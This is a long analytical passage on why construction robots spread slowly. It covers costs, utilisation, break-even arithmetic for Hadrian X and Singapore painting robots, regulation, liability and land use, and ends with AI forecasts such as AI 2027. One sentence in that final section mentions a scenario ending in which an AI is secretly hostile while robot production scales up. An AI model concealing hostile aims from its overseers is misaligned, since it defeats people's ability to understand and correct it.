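Spot is hard to justify for a single scan. The Swedish contractor NCC considered it for two occupied floors with about 50 irregular rooms, which two workers had scanned in five days. Spot walked at about a person's speed and someone had to lead it around first, so it saved neither time nor money. It would have done better on a site that needed the same scan every week. Cynthia Brosque, the Stanford lecturer, also told Sukel that contractors have to work out where to store and recharge a robot, and how to get it upstairs if there is no lift.

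Even a good scan may go unused. According to Construction Dive's *Construction Technology*, Amir Berman of Buildots, which turns site video into 3D records, complained that "data is an afterthought" on many projects and that useful findings stay buried in spreadsheets and emails. Buildots sells a remedy, but the problem is plausible, because a scan improves the building only if somebody compares it with the plan and sends a crew to fix the mistakes. An unread scan can still be useful later. Eric Wetzel, who runs a construction robotics laboratory at Auburn University, told Sukel that site records also support payment claims and lawsuits.

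Investors and software companies are putting money into the site records more than the robots. Buildots raised $130 million in September 2026. In July, Procore, which makes project-management software for builders, agreed to buy DroneDeploy for $845 million in cash. According to AEC Magazine's *Procore agrees to acquire DroneDeploy for $845m*, DroneDeploy's software builds 3D site records from pictures taken by drones, ground robots, and mobile, fixed and wearable cameras. Construction Dive reported that in the announcement, Procore's chief executive, Ajei Gopal, said the purchase would help it build AI that tracks what happens on a project and acts on it. If that AI works, it would deal with the problem of unread scans. The robot is also replaceable, because a worker with a helmet camera can supply pictures to the same software.

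### Information, mistakes and other trades

One explanation for why these robots spread first is that they handle information and barely touch materials, their mistakes cost little, and no other trade has to change its work for them. All three reasons fit scanning fairly well, but only the first fits layout.

Scanning robots touch only the floor, and layout printers add only ink. Neither has to handle the stiff mortar, curved bricks or loose steel that caused trouble for robots that build. Bricks & Bytes reports that robots now see and move around well enough, but that precise fastening, finishing and assembly are still hard. Working with materials makes a robot's job harder and often riskier, and BuiltWorlds thinks cost and risk are why so few firms regularly use driverless heavy machinery. Robots that work with materials can still see repeat use, as Canvas and TyBot showed, and the investors'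 report puts rebar tying and earthmoving in regular production alongside layout and scanning.

Contractors seem to buy layout robots because layout mistakes are expensive. On a healthcare project in Memphis, manual layout errors on the first two floors led to over $130,000 of rework, according to Project Production Institute's *Scalable Robotic Automation for Multi-Scope Construction Tasks in an Evolving Labor Market*. The glazing contractor then used a layout robot on the remaining floors. Accuracy was the most common reason for using robots in both of BuiltWorlds' 2026 tallies, at 39 percent in one and 75 percent in the other. In the first, only 16 percent mentioned cutting costs.

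A layout mistake is easy to fix only until someone builds on it. A foreman can check a printed line with a tape measure before that happens, whereas a crooked brick soon has another row on top. Most scanning mistakes are easy to fix because someone can scan again, at least until drywall covers the pipes.

Layout robots also require other trades to change how they work. Dusty Robotics' *Multi-Trade Layout* says that layout used to be the subcontractors' job, and that general contractors now have to take part in it. Walls & Ceilings reported that on PCI's Seattle project, the general contractor made every trade, from plumbing to fire protection, hand over its drawings. In Los Angeles, preparing one combined file took about five working days per floor and 204 extra labour hours. The Huntsville team wished it had brought the robot in earlier to leave more time for planning.

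Most of this extra work happens in an office before the crews arrive, though. An electrician has to send a file and trust somebody else's layout line, but still installs conduit in the usual way. The general contractor can also require the extra work, and benefits from it by having fewer disputes about whose pipe is in the wrong place. General contractors in the 1990s had less reason to prepare a site for a subcontractor's robot. The trades save labour, and in Huntsville they helped pay the rent on the robot.

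Layout robots need a good digital model of the building, which will probably limit how far they spread. BuiltWorlds' research director told Building Design+Construction in 2024 that most construction robots need some kind of building model, and that large parts of the industry make little use of BIM. For example, a small housebuilder who works from paper drawings has no file to load into a layout robot.

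## When does a construction robot pay for itself?

Contractors can rent a layout robot for $8,000 to $12,000 a month, according to the investors' report that Bricks & Bytes summarises. In Huntsville the printer marked 20,000 square feet in five days. If that were the contractor's only floor that month, the rent would come to 40 to 60 cents a square foot. If the contractor had a floor that size every week, the rent would come to 10 to 15 cents a square foot.

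### The cost formula

The same arithmetic works for any construction robot, rented or bought. Add up what the robot costs in a year and divide by what it produces in a year:

cost per unit = (capital + service + transport + crew) ÷ (rate × hours)

Capital is the purchase price spread over the machine's working life, with interest. Service is maintenance and repairs, and transport is the cost of moving the robot between sites and setting it up. Crew means everyone who operates the robot, loads it with material and does the parts of the task it can't. The rate is output per hour of work, and the hours are those the robot actually works. The calculation can omit materials because they cost about the same whether a robot or a person installs them.

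Capital and most of the service cost stay the same whether the robot works or sits in a yard, so doubling its working hours reduces these costs per unit of work as much as doubling its speed, the figure makers advertise.

Warszawski and Rosenfeld, in *Economic Analysis of Robots Employment in Building*, turned the sum around in 1997 and worked out the highest price at which a robot would break even. They assumed a five-year life, 7 percent interest, repairs costing a tenth of the price each year, labour at $25 an hour and $500 for each move to a new site. For a robot that saves two workers, they got these prices:

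| Hours worked a year | 5 sites a year | 20 sites a year | 40 sites a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $60,000 | $39,000 | $9,000 |
| 1,000 | $128,000 | $106,000 | $77,000 |
| 1,500 | $196,000 | $174,000 | $145,000 |

A robot that does 500 hours of work on 40 small sites is worth almost nothing, although the same machine is worth $196,000 to a firm with five big sites. And $500 per move is a low cost, since it would not cover the crane that helps assemble TyBot.

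Wages matter nearly as much as hours. When Warszawski and Rosenfeld halved the wage to $12.50, the value of a robot that paints outside walls fell from $174,000 to $68,000. That helps explain why *Cost Assessment Framework for Construction Robots* (2024), a Chinese study, found that robots had no overall cost advantage over ordinary methods. The robots that were cheaper were all more than 2.9 times as efficient as a human worker. Surveying and marking robots did best on cost, and decoration robots did worst.

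Construction Executive's *Robotics Boost Construction Efficiency* summarises a different study, of ten robots on real projects. The robots worked up to 2.3 times as fast as people but needed human oversight in 80 percent of cases. The two studies may not measure efficiency in the same way, and where wages are higher, a robot doesn't have to be 2.9 times as efficient to pay for itself. Still, the comparison suggests that many robots are near break-even, where the number of hours they work determines whether they pay for themselves.

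### Where the hours go

One shift a day, five days a week, is about 2,000 hours a year. Utilisation is the share of those hours in which the machine does paid work.

Robots lose some of their working time to moving between sites. The Sentiment reported that when Hadrian X built its first display home, in July 2020, it left on a Tuesday and got back on Saturday afternoon, having built for three and a half shifts, or about 70 percent of the five days. Waiting takes more time than moving. SAM seems to have lost about half its time in Reno to waiting, and the floor printer in Los Angeles also had to wait for other trades. Robots also lose time to the weather and to weeks when no suitable job is ready.

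These losses multiply. If a robot spends 70 percent of its days on the job, loses a tenth of those to weather, waits for half of each working day and is booked for 60 percent of the year, it works 19 percent of the time, or about 380 hours a year. The weather and booking figures are guesses, but none of the four is unusually bad, and together they put the robot far below the 1,500 to 2,000 hours that Warszawski and Navon thought it needed.

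A faster robot can make this worse, because it runs out of work sooner. Warszawski and Rosenfeld considered a machine that smooths concrete floors at 500 square metres an hour. An eight-storey building with 8,000 square metres of floor would keep it busy for only 16 hours, so it would need more than 90 such buildings a year to work 1,500 hours. Crews pour each floor on a different day, so the machine would also need eight trips to each building. Warszawski and Rosenfeld estimated that it would be worth $10,000 to $30,000 to a firm with 500 hours of work for it.

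Warszawski and Rosenfeld had built a prototype at the other extreme, a slow robot called TAMIR that could build interior walls, set tiles, plaster and paint. They estimated that a single building of the same size would give it 1,600 to 4,000 hours of work, and that it could be worth more than $300,000 to its owner, against a likely price of $100,000 to $150,000. They were judging their own invention, and they assumed that builders would adapt their designs to it, with wide enough doorways and few small rooms.

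Their best ratio of benefit to cost came from adding automatic control to a crane the contractor already had. The crane is busy anyway, so the contractor doesn't have to find extra work for the new equipment. They thought this would pay for itself at almost any wage. Earthmoving and pile-driving machines are now being automated in a similar way, mostly on solar farms. According to the investors' report, kits that make existing machines autonomous raise installation rates by 25 to 40 percent.

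### Hadrian X at A$7.8 million

FBR's filings give enough detail for a full worked example. The A$7.8 million price comes from the New South Wales agreement, which also depended on the builder, Fraser Lyne, finding financing or a partner (FBR, 2025). *FBR signs $7.8m Hadrian X robotic bricklayer deal with Habitat* (Cotton) reports the same price in a deal with a builder in the Northern Territory.

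FBR also sells finished walls. FBR (2026) announced a contract in the Australian state of Victoria under which AMOVEO must buy at least 5,400 square metres of wall over 24 months for A$400,000 to A$450,000, or about A$74 to A$83 a square metre, including blocks and adhesive. At Hadrian's record speed of 36 square metres an hour, the whole contract would take 150 hours, or about an hour and a half a week. The two-year income, before subtracting the cost of materials, is less than 6 percent of the machine's price.

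The comparison is a bit unfair to FBR. The 5,400 square metres are a minimum, the machine can work for other customers in between, and it may cost FBR much less than A$7.8 million to build. A better test is how much wall a Hadrian would have to build each year to cover its costs.

How soon a construction robot pays for itself depends on its speed on real jobs. FBR's *Hadrian® sets new speed record* reports that the company timed the record from the first block to the last, on a test structure. It used no adhesive because it wanted to reuse the blocks, though it says adhesive would hardly have changed the time. Hadrian robots have been slower on houses. The Florida home that took Hadrian a single shift had 146 square metres of wall, according to FBR, which is about 18 square metres an hour if the shift lasted eight hours. For a house that FBR built in Western Australia in 2021, an earlier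 Hadrian laid 355 square metres of wall in 29 laying hours, or about 12 an hour.

Now suppose the machine lasts ten years and its owner pays 7 percent interest. Capital then costs about A$1.1 million a year. Add A$390,000 for service (5 percent of the price), A$360,000 for a crew of three and A$100,000 for transport, and the total is A$1.96 million. These are assumptions, and fairly kind ones. Warszawski and Rosenfeld's five-year life and 10 percent for repairs would put capital and repairs alone at A$2.7 million. The cost of each square metre, without blocks or adhesive, would be:

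| Hours worked a year | At 12 m² an hour | At 18 m² an hour | At 36 m² an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | A$817 | A$544 | A$272 |
| 1,000 | A$163 | A$109 | A$54 |
| 2,000 | A$82 | A$54 | A$27 |

(In a quiet year the crew and transport would cost less, but capital and service make up three quarters of the total.)

In 2020 Mike Pivac, then FBR's chief executive, told Global Construction Review that laying bricks and blocks by hand costs between $10 and $100 a square metre around the world, and that Hadrian could already compete across much of that range at 200 blocks an hour. The table suggests that the claim about Hadrian could be true if the machine works all year, but is far from true if it works only 200 hours a year.

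The AMOVEO price also has to cover the materials. If those take A$30 of every A$80, A$50 is left to pay for the machine, which must build about 39,000 square metres of wall a year to break even. That is around 110 houses like the one in Western Australia, or 270 like the one in Florida. At the Florida speed, this would take more than 2,100 hours, too many for one shift a day. At the record speed it would take about 1,100 hours, which is possible only if the machine is busy more than half the time and never slows down.

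Small Caps reported that FBR has a non-binding agreement with AMOVEO and another partner under which about 200 homes would be built in 12 months from Hadrian walls and factory-made service cores. That could give one machine nearly a full year of work, or more than a year if the houses are large. But FBR's own target for this year, in *2026 Strategic Milestones and Path to Commercial Scalability* (2026), was paid work on at least 20 homes. Even if all 20 were as large as the Western Australian house, they would give one machine less than a fifth of the wall it needs.

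### Three painting robots and one painter

The subcontractor Edmund Ng says that a painting robot in Singapore costs S$80,000 to S$180,000, and that one worker with three robots does the work of six. Three robots would therefore cost S$240,000 to S$540,000 and save the labor of five painters.

A painter's cost depends on the wage, the government levy on foreign workers, and the housing and transport the employer pays for, so the table below uses three possible totals. It includes annual service at 10 percent of the robot's price, the rate Warszawski and Rosenfeld used, and leaves out interest.

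| Full monthly cost of a painter | Cheapest robots, always busy | Dearest robots, always busy | Cheapest robots, busy half the time | Dearest robots, busy half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S$2,000 | 2.5 years | 8.2 years | 6.7 years | 90 years |
| S$3,000 | 1.5 years | 4.3 years | 3.6 years | 15 years |
| S$4,000 | 1.1 years | 2.9 years | 2.5 years | 8.2 years |

The cheap robots can pay for themselves within a few years even if they are idle half the time, but the expensive ones need steady work and must replace painters who are fairly expensive to employ. These estimates also assume that one worker using robots can do the work of six, a figure from a subcontractor who started using robots only in 2025. If the real figure were four, the cheapest robots would take 2.9 years to pay back at S$3,000 a month instead of 1.5, and the most expensive would take ten years.

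Singapore's painting robots cost far less than Hadrian, and painting work is easier to find, since every block of flats has walls to paint. The government is also creating work for robots. Ng reports that 16 of the 31 public housing projects put out to tender since 2025 will use robots of some kind. Grants cover part of the price, but one contractor said the money may take two to three years to arrive, which is a long wait for a small firm.

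### Why faster walls don't make a much faster house

A robot might also be worth buying because it finishes early, even if it saves little labour. How much time it saves on the whole project depends on how much of the schedule its task takes up. If a share p of the schedule goes k times faster, the whole project goes this many times faster:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much running part of a program on more processors speeds up the whole program.

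Suppose a house with block walls takes 150 working days, and the walls take 15 of them, so p is 0.1. If a Hadrian builds the walls ten times as fast, k is 10, and the whole house goes up 1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.01) = 1.10 times as fast, in 136.5 days. A robot that built the walls instantly would cut the total to 135 days, so FBR could save at most another day and a half by making the Hadrian faster. If the walls took 30 of the 150 days, the tenfold speed-up would cut the total to 123 days.

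Only work that the rest of the project has to wait for counts towards p. The roof of a block house can't go on until the walls are up, so Hadrian's time savings count in full. But on an American house with a timber frame, masons can often lay the brick veneer while electricians and drywall crews work inside, so finishing it sooner may not let the family move in any earlier.

FBR's plans seem to take account of this. FBR says its Hadrian Homes concept aims to deliver a standard house, from groundworks to completion, in under 100 days. If those are calendar days, the 150-day house above, which takes about 210 calendar days, would have to be built 2.1 times as fast. Even building the walls instantly would achieve that only if walls took up more than half of the schedule. So the concept, as FBR described it in February, combines Hadrian with other robots and factory-made parts. FBR applied to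 a Western Australian government fund for help launching it and was turned down.

The same limit applies to large projects. According to the investors' report, robotic layout shortens a large commercial project by 7 to 10 days, which is at most 2 percent of a two-year job of about 500 working days. The saving may still be worthwhile, because supervisors, cranes and site offices cost money every day on a big site. If they cost $10,000 a day, saving a week and a half would pay for most of a year's subscription.

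### Who pays and who gains

The firm that pays for the robot often isn't the one that benefits. If the building is finished two weeks early, the owner can start charging rent sooner, and the general contractor saves two weeks of running the site. The subcontractor who bought the robot gets its usual fixed price, and keeps only what it saves on labour unless the contract pays for finishing early. If the robot saves a lot of labour, rival subcontractors will eventually get one too and bid lower, so much of the saving will go to the owner.

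The same thing happens inside a firm. One project bears the cost and risk of a pilot, while the benefits are long-term and go to the whole organisation. Bricks & Bytes lists this among the ways that pilots fail. A manager with a budget to meet on one building has little reason to pay for lessons that will help a colleague on the next. According to the investors' report, specialist subcontractors adopt rebar-tying robots fastest because they do the same work on many projects and can learn from each. They can also keep the machine busier, though they still depend on the general contractor to prepare the site.

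Thin margins make all of this harder. Alsever (2019), in *How robots are changing the construction industry*, attributes the industry's caution to low profits, high risk and tight timelines, and notes that contractors who add new technology have to rethink how they work, which adds more cost and risk. Suppose a subcontractor expects a 5 percent margin, or $50,000, on a $1 million job, and a robot would save $30,000 if all goes well. If it goes badly and the job runs ten days late, penalties of $5,000 a day would wipe out the profit. The robot would have to succeed five times in eight just to break even on average, and many first trials probably have worse odds. A large firm could absorb a loss on one job and make it up through savings on later ones, but a small firm may not have enough later jobs to do that.

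The gains can also be hard to see. The investors' report estimates that robotic scanning on a $50 million project costs $3,500 to $5,500 a month, helps avoid $80,000 to $150,000 in legal claims, and pays for itself in under six months. Over a two-year project, the fees would add up to $84,000 to $132,000, about as much as the benefit. The scans could still be a good deal, since one large dispute can cost far more than that. But a claim that never happens doesn't show up in anyone's accounts, so the manager who pays the monthly fee can't point to the savings.

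Monumental sells contractors the finished work instead of the machine, which removes most of these problems for them. It charges about what a human bricklaying gang would, according to Bricks & Bytes, and bears the loss when its robots sit idle. Bricks & Bytes also reports that it turns down jobs that don't suit its robots, which keeps the rate up but leaves fewer jobs to fill the year. It aims to take on the rest of the outside wall next (blockwork, insulation, and window and door frames), which would give each robot more hours on a site before anyone has to move it.

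## How much do regulation and liability hold construction robots back?

A robot that would pay for itself can still be illegal to drive to the site or run beside workers, and an inspector can reject what it builds. Hadrian X is a good test of how much these obstacles matter because it faced more of them than most construction robots. It glues blocks together instead of using mortar, rides on a truck, and was sent to work overseas.

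### Building codes

Building codes mostly regulate the finished work, whether a person or a robot did it. SAM laid ordinary bricks in ordinary mortar and TyBot ties bars with ordinary wire, so an inspector could judge their work by the same rules as work done by hand. Codes become an obstacle when a robot uses a new material, as Hadrian does.

American codes make new materials hard to introduce. The International Residential Code mostly spells out how to build, not how well the result must perform. A local official can approve an alternative if the builder proves that it works as well. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, adds that designers generally won't specify a new building system until one of the big testing laboratories has tested it. New editions of the model codes come out every three to five years, but the codes took more than a decade to allow tall buildings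 of heavy timber, and some states still use editions from 2012 or 2015. The country has about 20,000 local permitting authorities, so the maker of a new wall system may have to convince many of them separately.

Hadrian won approval in Florida. In August 2024 it built a 697-block test structure in Fort Myers, and FBR reported that an independent structural engineer found the walls consistent with the design and up to standard. The first home passed its structural check soon afterwards, which allowed the rest of the construction to go ahead, according to The Market Online's *The Hadrian X robotic brick layer on site in the US*. An engineer also signed off the next two homes. FBR's *Joint Venture Option Period Concludes* (2025) reported ten code-compliant houses in total. All of this comes from FBR, and an engineer's approval of a house in Fort Myers doesn't oblige officials in other states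 to accept the next one. But ten houses for several builders is decent evidence that the building code wasn't what stopped Hadrian in Florida.

CRH still let its option on the joint venture lapse. According to The Motley Fool Australia's *This ASX robotics stock just crashed 49% amid $1.1b blow* (2025), the venture would have brought FBR a conditional order for 20 machines at US$2 million each, with more orders to follow once the machines met targets for gross margin and fleet utilisation.

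### Driving the robot to work

In April 2026 FBR announced that it was sending its American Hadrian machine home because the machine's temporary exemption from the rules of two federal agencies was about to expire. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates engine emissions, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety.

A foreign truck that doesn't meet American standards can enter the country only for limited purposes. The EPA's *Temporary exemptions for imported engines/equipment* (eCFR) lets in noncompliant engines for testing or display. The exemption lasts a year unless the agency extends it. The owner generally can't sell or lease the engine under the exemption, and the engine must leave the country before the exemption expires. NHTSA has a similar exemption for research and demonstrations, and requires proof within 30 days of the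 end of the stay that the importer has exported or destroyed the vehicle.

The machine arrived in July 2024, so by April 2026 it had been there for 21 months. If FBR used the testing or display exemption, the EPA must have extended it at least once, which suggests the regulators were fairly accommodating.

These rules made it hard to build an ordinary business around that machine, but FBR could have put the same boom on an American truck. It had already bought trucks for American Hadrians, though it has since sold them, and it says it will send "US-spec" Hadrians when it has work for them. The exemption also ran out more than a year after CRH's option did, and its expiry removed a machine that had no steady customer. If CRH had ordered 20 Hadrians, the cost of compliant trucks would probably have been a minor part of a US$40 million deal.

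Most construction robots avoid this problem because they travel in a van or on a trailer. For machines that drive on public roads but aren't trucks, the European Union's *Regulation on the approval and market surveillance of non-road mobile machinery* (2024) creates common approval rules, which could spare makers from meeting each country's rules separately.

### Working beside people

The United States has no federal workplace standard specific to robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration relies on general rules, including employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. Many robot makers also follow ISO 10218, an international safety standard revised in 2025, but it is voluntary and was written with factory robots in mind.

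The lack of specific rules hasn't kept robots off American sites. In 2019 Mortenson, a large contractor, was running driverless bulldozers on five wind farms. According to Alsever, software kept each machine within a set area, workers could shut it down remotely, and one person often watched several machines. Eric Sellman, a Mortenson vice president, told her that there was no "rule book yet on how robots and people will work together". The sites covered 100 square miles or more, and few people were at risk of being hit.

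The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and sets rules for autonomous mobile machines. These machines must either work inside an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, and some will need both. Each must also have a supervisor, who can watch remotely. The supervisor can start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see its work area, directly or through a camera. The machine must not be able to run when the supervision system is off.

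An enclosed zone is a problem on a building site because it keeps the other trades out. Japanese contractors had this problem in the 1980s, when safety rules kept workers away from running robots. The detection option lets a robot share the floor with an electrician if its sensors are good enough. The regulation also sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise, so it shouldn't rule out the arrangement in Singapore where one worker supervises three painting robots.

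Paperwork may be the bigger burden for small companies. A maker has to document a machine's risks and how it reduced them. If the machine is autonomous, the maker also has to document how it developed and tested the system that interprets the sensor data. Authorities can demand the source code of the safety software if they have good reason. These duties also apply to firms that build machines for their own use, so they apply to Monumental even though it sells walls rather than robots.

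Some details of the EU's machinery rules are still missing. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for AI safety functions from the EU's AI Act into machinery law. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write them in, and the harmonised standards explaining how to comply aren't available yet. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to assess risks against current technical standards and the state of the science in the meantime, partly to protect themselves from liability. In January 2026 machine makers asked for a delay to the cybersecurity provisions. They worried that people would interpret some requirements in different ways, according to CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity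 provisions* (2026).

This uncertainty could slow European robots over the next few years, but it can't explain their slow adoption so far. Machines that reach the European market before 20 January 2027 only have to meet the 2006 directive, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) points out.

### Drones

A building site is one of the easier places to fly a drone legally. The basic American rule for small commercial drones requires a certified pilot to keep the aircraft in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver, and most sites are small enough for one person to see across. But the rule makes it harder to leave a drone on a site to fly by itself every night, or to fly drones at many sites from one office.

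Import limits are a newer problem. Construction Dive reports that Chinese drones are American builders' top choice and now face tariffs. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also stopped approving most new foreign-made models, though builders could keep flying the ones they had. A contractor may therefore pay more for a drone or keep an old one longer. Neither seems likely to end drone surveying, which spread early and needs only a camera in the air. Procore agreed to buy DroneDeploy seven months after the FCC's decision, so at least one large buyer doesn't seem to expect site pictures to become scarce.

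### Who is at fault after an accident?

If a bricklaying robot drops a block on a plumber, liability could fall on the subcontractor running the machine, the general contractor who sent the plumber to work nearby, the manufacturer that wrote the software, or the architect whose model might have put the wall in the wrong place. Jose Luis Blanco of the consultancy McKinsey raised this question of liability with Alsever and added that "no one wants to be the first one when it goes south". A firm that follows the usual method knows how courts and insurers will treat an accident.

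Liability can raise building costs. Potter partly blames New York's high costs on strict tower crane rules and on liability law that makes it easier for injured workers to sue, which drives up insurance. There is less evidence that liability has kept any robot from being used. Contractors have used driverless bulldozers and robots on scaffolds, and liability was not among the most common reasons Japanese developers gave in 1996 for why their robots saw so little use.

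Selling finished work also makes it simpler to decide who is at fault. Monumental makes the robot, operates it and holds the subcontract for the wall, so a general contractor can treat an accident much like one caused by any other bricklaying firm. A contractor who buys a robot and alters it may take on the manufacturer's legal duties, because the Machinery Regulation applies them to anyone who makes a substantial modification (broadly, a change the manufacturer didn't plan for that creates a new hazard or increases an existing one).

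### Unions

The bricklayers' union welcomed Construction Robotics' MULE, which leaves the mason in charge, but members were warier of the company's other machine, SAM. Bob Arnold, who ran the union's training arm, told Alsever that "they feel that it's replacing them, and, in a way, it could". The union trained its members to use both machines anyway. In San Francisco, Canvas had union finishers run its drywall robot from the start.

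American building unions have sometimes opposed changes that reduce their members' work. Potter mentions that plumbers' unions lobbied against cheap plastic pipe and that the elevator installers' union resists prefabrication. Those disputes were over materials and factory work, which can take a whole job away from the site. Most construction robots in use so far still need a tradesperson beside them, who can be a union member. Only about one in ten American construction workers belongs to a union, so union opposition couldn't explain slow adoption nationwide even if it were stronger.

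### Land-use rules and small builders

Land-use rules aren't aimed at robots, but they may matter more than any of these if D'Amico and colleagues are right to blame them for weak construction productivity. In their model, a large project is less likely to get a permit than a small one, so developers propose smaller projects. This keeps firms small, because a hundred sites with two houses each are harder to manage than two sites with a hundred houses each. Small firms then invest less in new technology because they have fewer houses over which to spread its cost. Ordinary barriers to entry, such as a costly licence, would instead leave fewer, larger firms.

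Their data fit this account. Two fifths of the workers who build new single-family homes are in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2 percent in manufacturing. In the 1960s the biggest builders worked on tracts of more than 5,000 acres and put up thousands of homes on each. In a recent sample of 3,600 parcels bought for houses, the median parcel was seven acres. Builders with at least 500 employees complete four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. D'Amico and his colleagues estimate that if half of this link between size and productivity is causal, residential builders would be about 60 percent more productive with manufacturing's mix of firm sizes.

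Small projects leave a robot idle between jobs. At four houses an acre, a seven-acre parcel holds 28 houses. The break-even estimate for a Hadrian was 110 to 270 houses a year, depending on their size, so it would need four to ten such parcels every year, close enough together for one machine to serve and ready for walls at the right times. One of the big tracts of the 1960s could have kept one working for years on a single site.

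The argument is weaker if the productivity gap between large and small builders partly reflects subcontracting, as it may. Large home builders subcontract about 92 percent of their construction costs, against an average of 84 percent. A builder that does 8 percent of the work itself needs about half the staff per house of one that does 16 percent, even if the house takes the same total labour. That could account for a good part of the fourfold gap. Revenue per employee is also only about 5 percent lower in a city as strictly regulated as San Francisco than in one as strict as Atlanta.

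Potter objects more broadly that construction productivity has stagnated in other countries too, which counts against an explanation based on American local government, although other countries also restrict building. He also attributes much of the stagnation to the work itself, because sites vary, buildings are bulky and materials are already cheap, though he still counts growing regulation among the causes. He is more sceptical that firm size matters. Buteau's *Lessons from Brian Potter* quotes him as writing that large builders use much the same methods as small ones and generally don't build more cheaply. If so, larger firms might not buy robots either. D'Amico and his colleagues could reply that output per worker boomed after the war, when sites also varied and houses were just as bulky.

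### Singapore's requirement to use robots

Singapore's government is trying to speed up adoption. JTC, the agency that develops the country's industrial estates, has required robots in its construction tenders since late 2025, Ng reports. In October 2024, after ten trials, the Housing Board planned to use robots for painting and some plastering on about half of its new sites from 2025, according to Magzter's *Robots to paint walls for half of BTO built from 2025 sites*. Robots are due on 16 of the 31 projects it has tendered since then.

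Singapore's government has also removed a rule that stopped smart hoists from saving labour. The hoists carry people and materials up a building without a driver, but safety law required an operator on board. Regulators lifted the requirement after reviewing the first projects to use the hoists, as JTC's *New measures to accelerate productivity and innovation in the Built Environment Sector* describes. The projects have to put other safeguards in place, according to Southeast Asia Construction (2026).

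Most of the other measures deal with money and idle time. Under JTC's innovation tenders, a company whose pilot succeeds can work on other JTC projects without bidding again, which speeds the move from pilot to repeat use. Besides the grants, a new rental scheme is meant to let contractors try robots without a large upfront payment. Keefe Wayne Teo, whose company Fabrica AI supplies construction robots, told Southeast Asia Construction that many main contractors don't do any one task, such as grouting tiles, continuously, and that renting lets them pay for a robot only when they need it.

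A requirement can make a contractor bring a robot to the site, but the contractor still has to make it useful. Asher Lum of Expand Construction, which uses robots to level concrete, paint walls and grind floors, said at an industry event that buying a robot is easy and that "sustaining the deployment, or getting people to use the robot, is harder", according to JTC's *Transforming Construction Sites in Singapore with Automation*. The projects tendered since 2025 will show whether contractors keep using robots on private jobs, where no client requires them.

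### Rules or economics?

Economics explains more of the record so far than regulation and liability do. Only about five SAM machines were sold, although they faced no unusual legal obstacle. Hadrian faced several, but it passed the building code, obtained its exemptions and still lost its partner. Japan's contractors in the 1980s were rich and perhaps had more flexible codes, yet most of their robots disappeared. Singapore can order public projects to use robots but still has to help pay for them.

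Regulation can also affect whether a robot is profitable, though. Land-use limits and mandatory inspections don't forbid any robot, but both can reduce the hours it works in a year, which largely determine whether it pays for itself. The record also leaves out machines that nobody built because the approvals looked too slow. Construction Robotics chose ordinary bricks and mortar for SAM, which avoided problems with the building code but meant using the material that had troubled researchers for decades. An inventor who could have got a new wall system approved everywhere at once might have designed one that was easier for a machine to build.

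Some rules also start to matter only when machines are good enough to work by themselves. Requiring an operator in every hoist added no cost for Singapore's builders while hoists needed one anyway, but it became a barrier once a hoist could run by itself. The rule that Europe will impose requiring a supervisor for autonomous machines could become a barrier in the same way.

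## Which AI forecasts and threat models depend on fast construction?

Some forecasts assume that regulation won't be an obstacle. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans production and the usual red tape doesn't apply. Building the factories would still take time, and forecasters disagree about how long it would take and how much the delay would matter.

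### A million robots a month

*AI 2027* has two endings, and both include a rapid increase in robot production. In the slower, more hopeful one, AI designs the robots at superhuman speed, but production is slower because companies have to buy, assemble and ship machinery. They get around this by converting existing factories. The leading AI company buys a tenth of US car plants. Because the country makes about a million cars a month, those plants might make 100,000 robots a month. *AI 2027* projects a million a month within about five months, counting driverless vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids. In the other ending, where the AI is secretly hostile, production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028.

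In the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, people do much of the early building. AI watches factory workers through cameras and tells them how to install each piece of equipment, while other copies of the AI follow up with suppliers by phone. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. The group thinks this robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it could trade with everyone else. One of its reasons is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This comparison leaves out the steel mills, mines and power stations that supply the factory, so it is weak evidence by itself.

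They also assume that industry would convert about five times as fast as it did in the Second World War. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how fast ordinary managers and workers could convert or build factories. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles, and the report estimates six to ten months for an American car plant. A new factory takes at best six to nine months in China, and two years or more in most Western countries.

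Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think annual production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. The part most likely to run short is the high-precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Current output would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought every reducer.

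The million robots a month in *AI 2027* aren't directly comparable, because they include every kind of new robot. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners. Still, the scenario requires many factories to change over at once, in about half the time Ford needed.

Construction labour doesn't seem to limit this stage. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, which 40,000 people could build. That is about 7 percent of Singapore's construction workforce. So human crews could build the factories for the first wave of robots by ordinary methods. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build other robots, which they expect to shorten the timetable after the first few waves.

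Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since changed its dates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using the AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. These dates are for software milestones, and a robot economy would have to come later.

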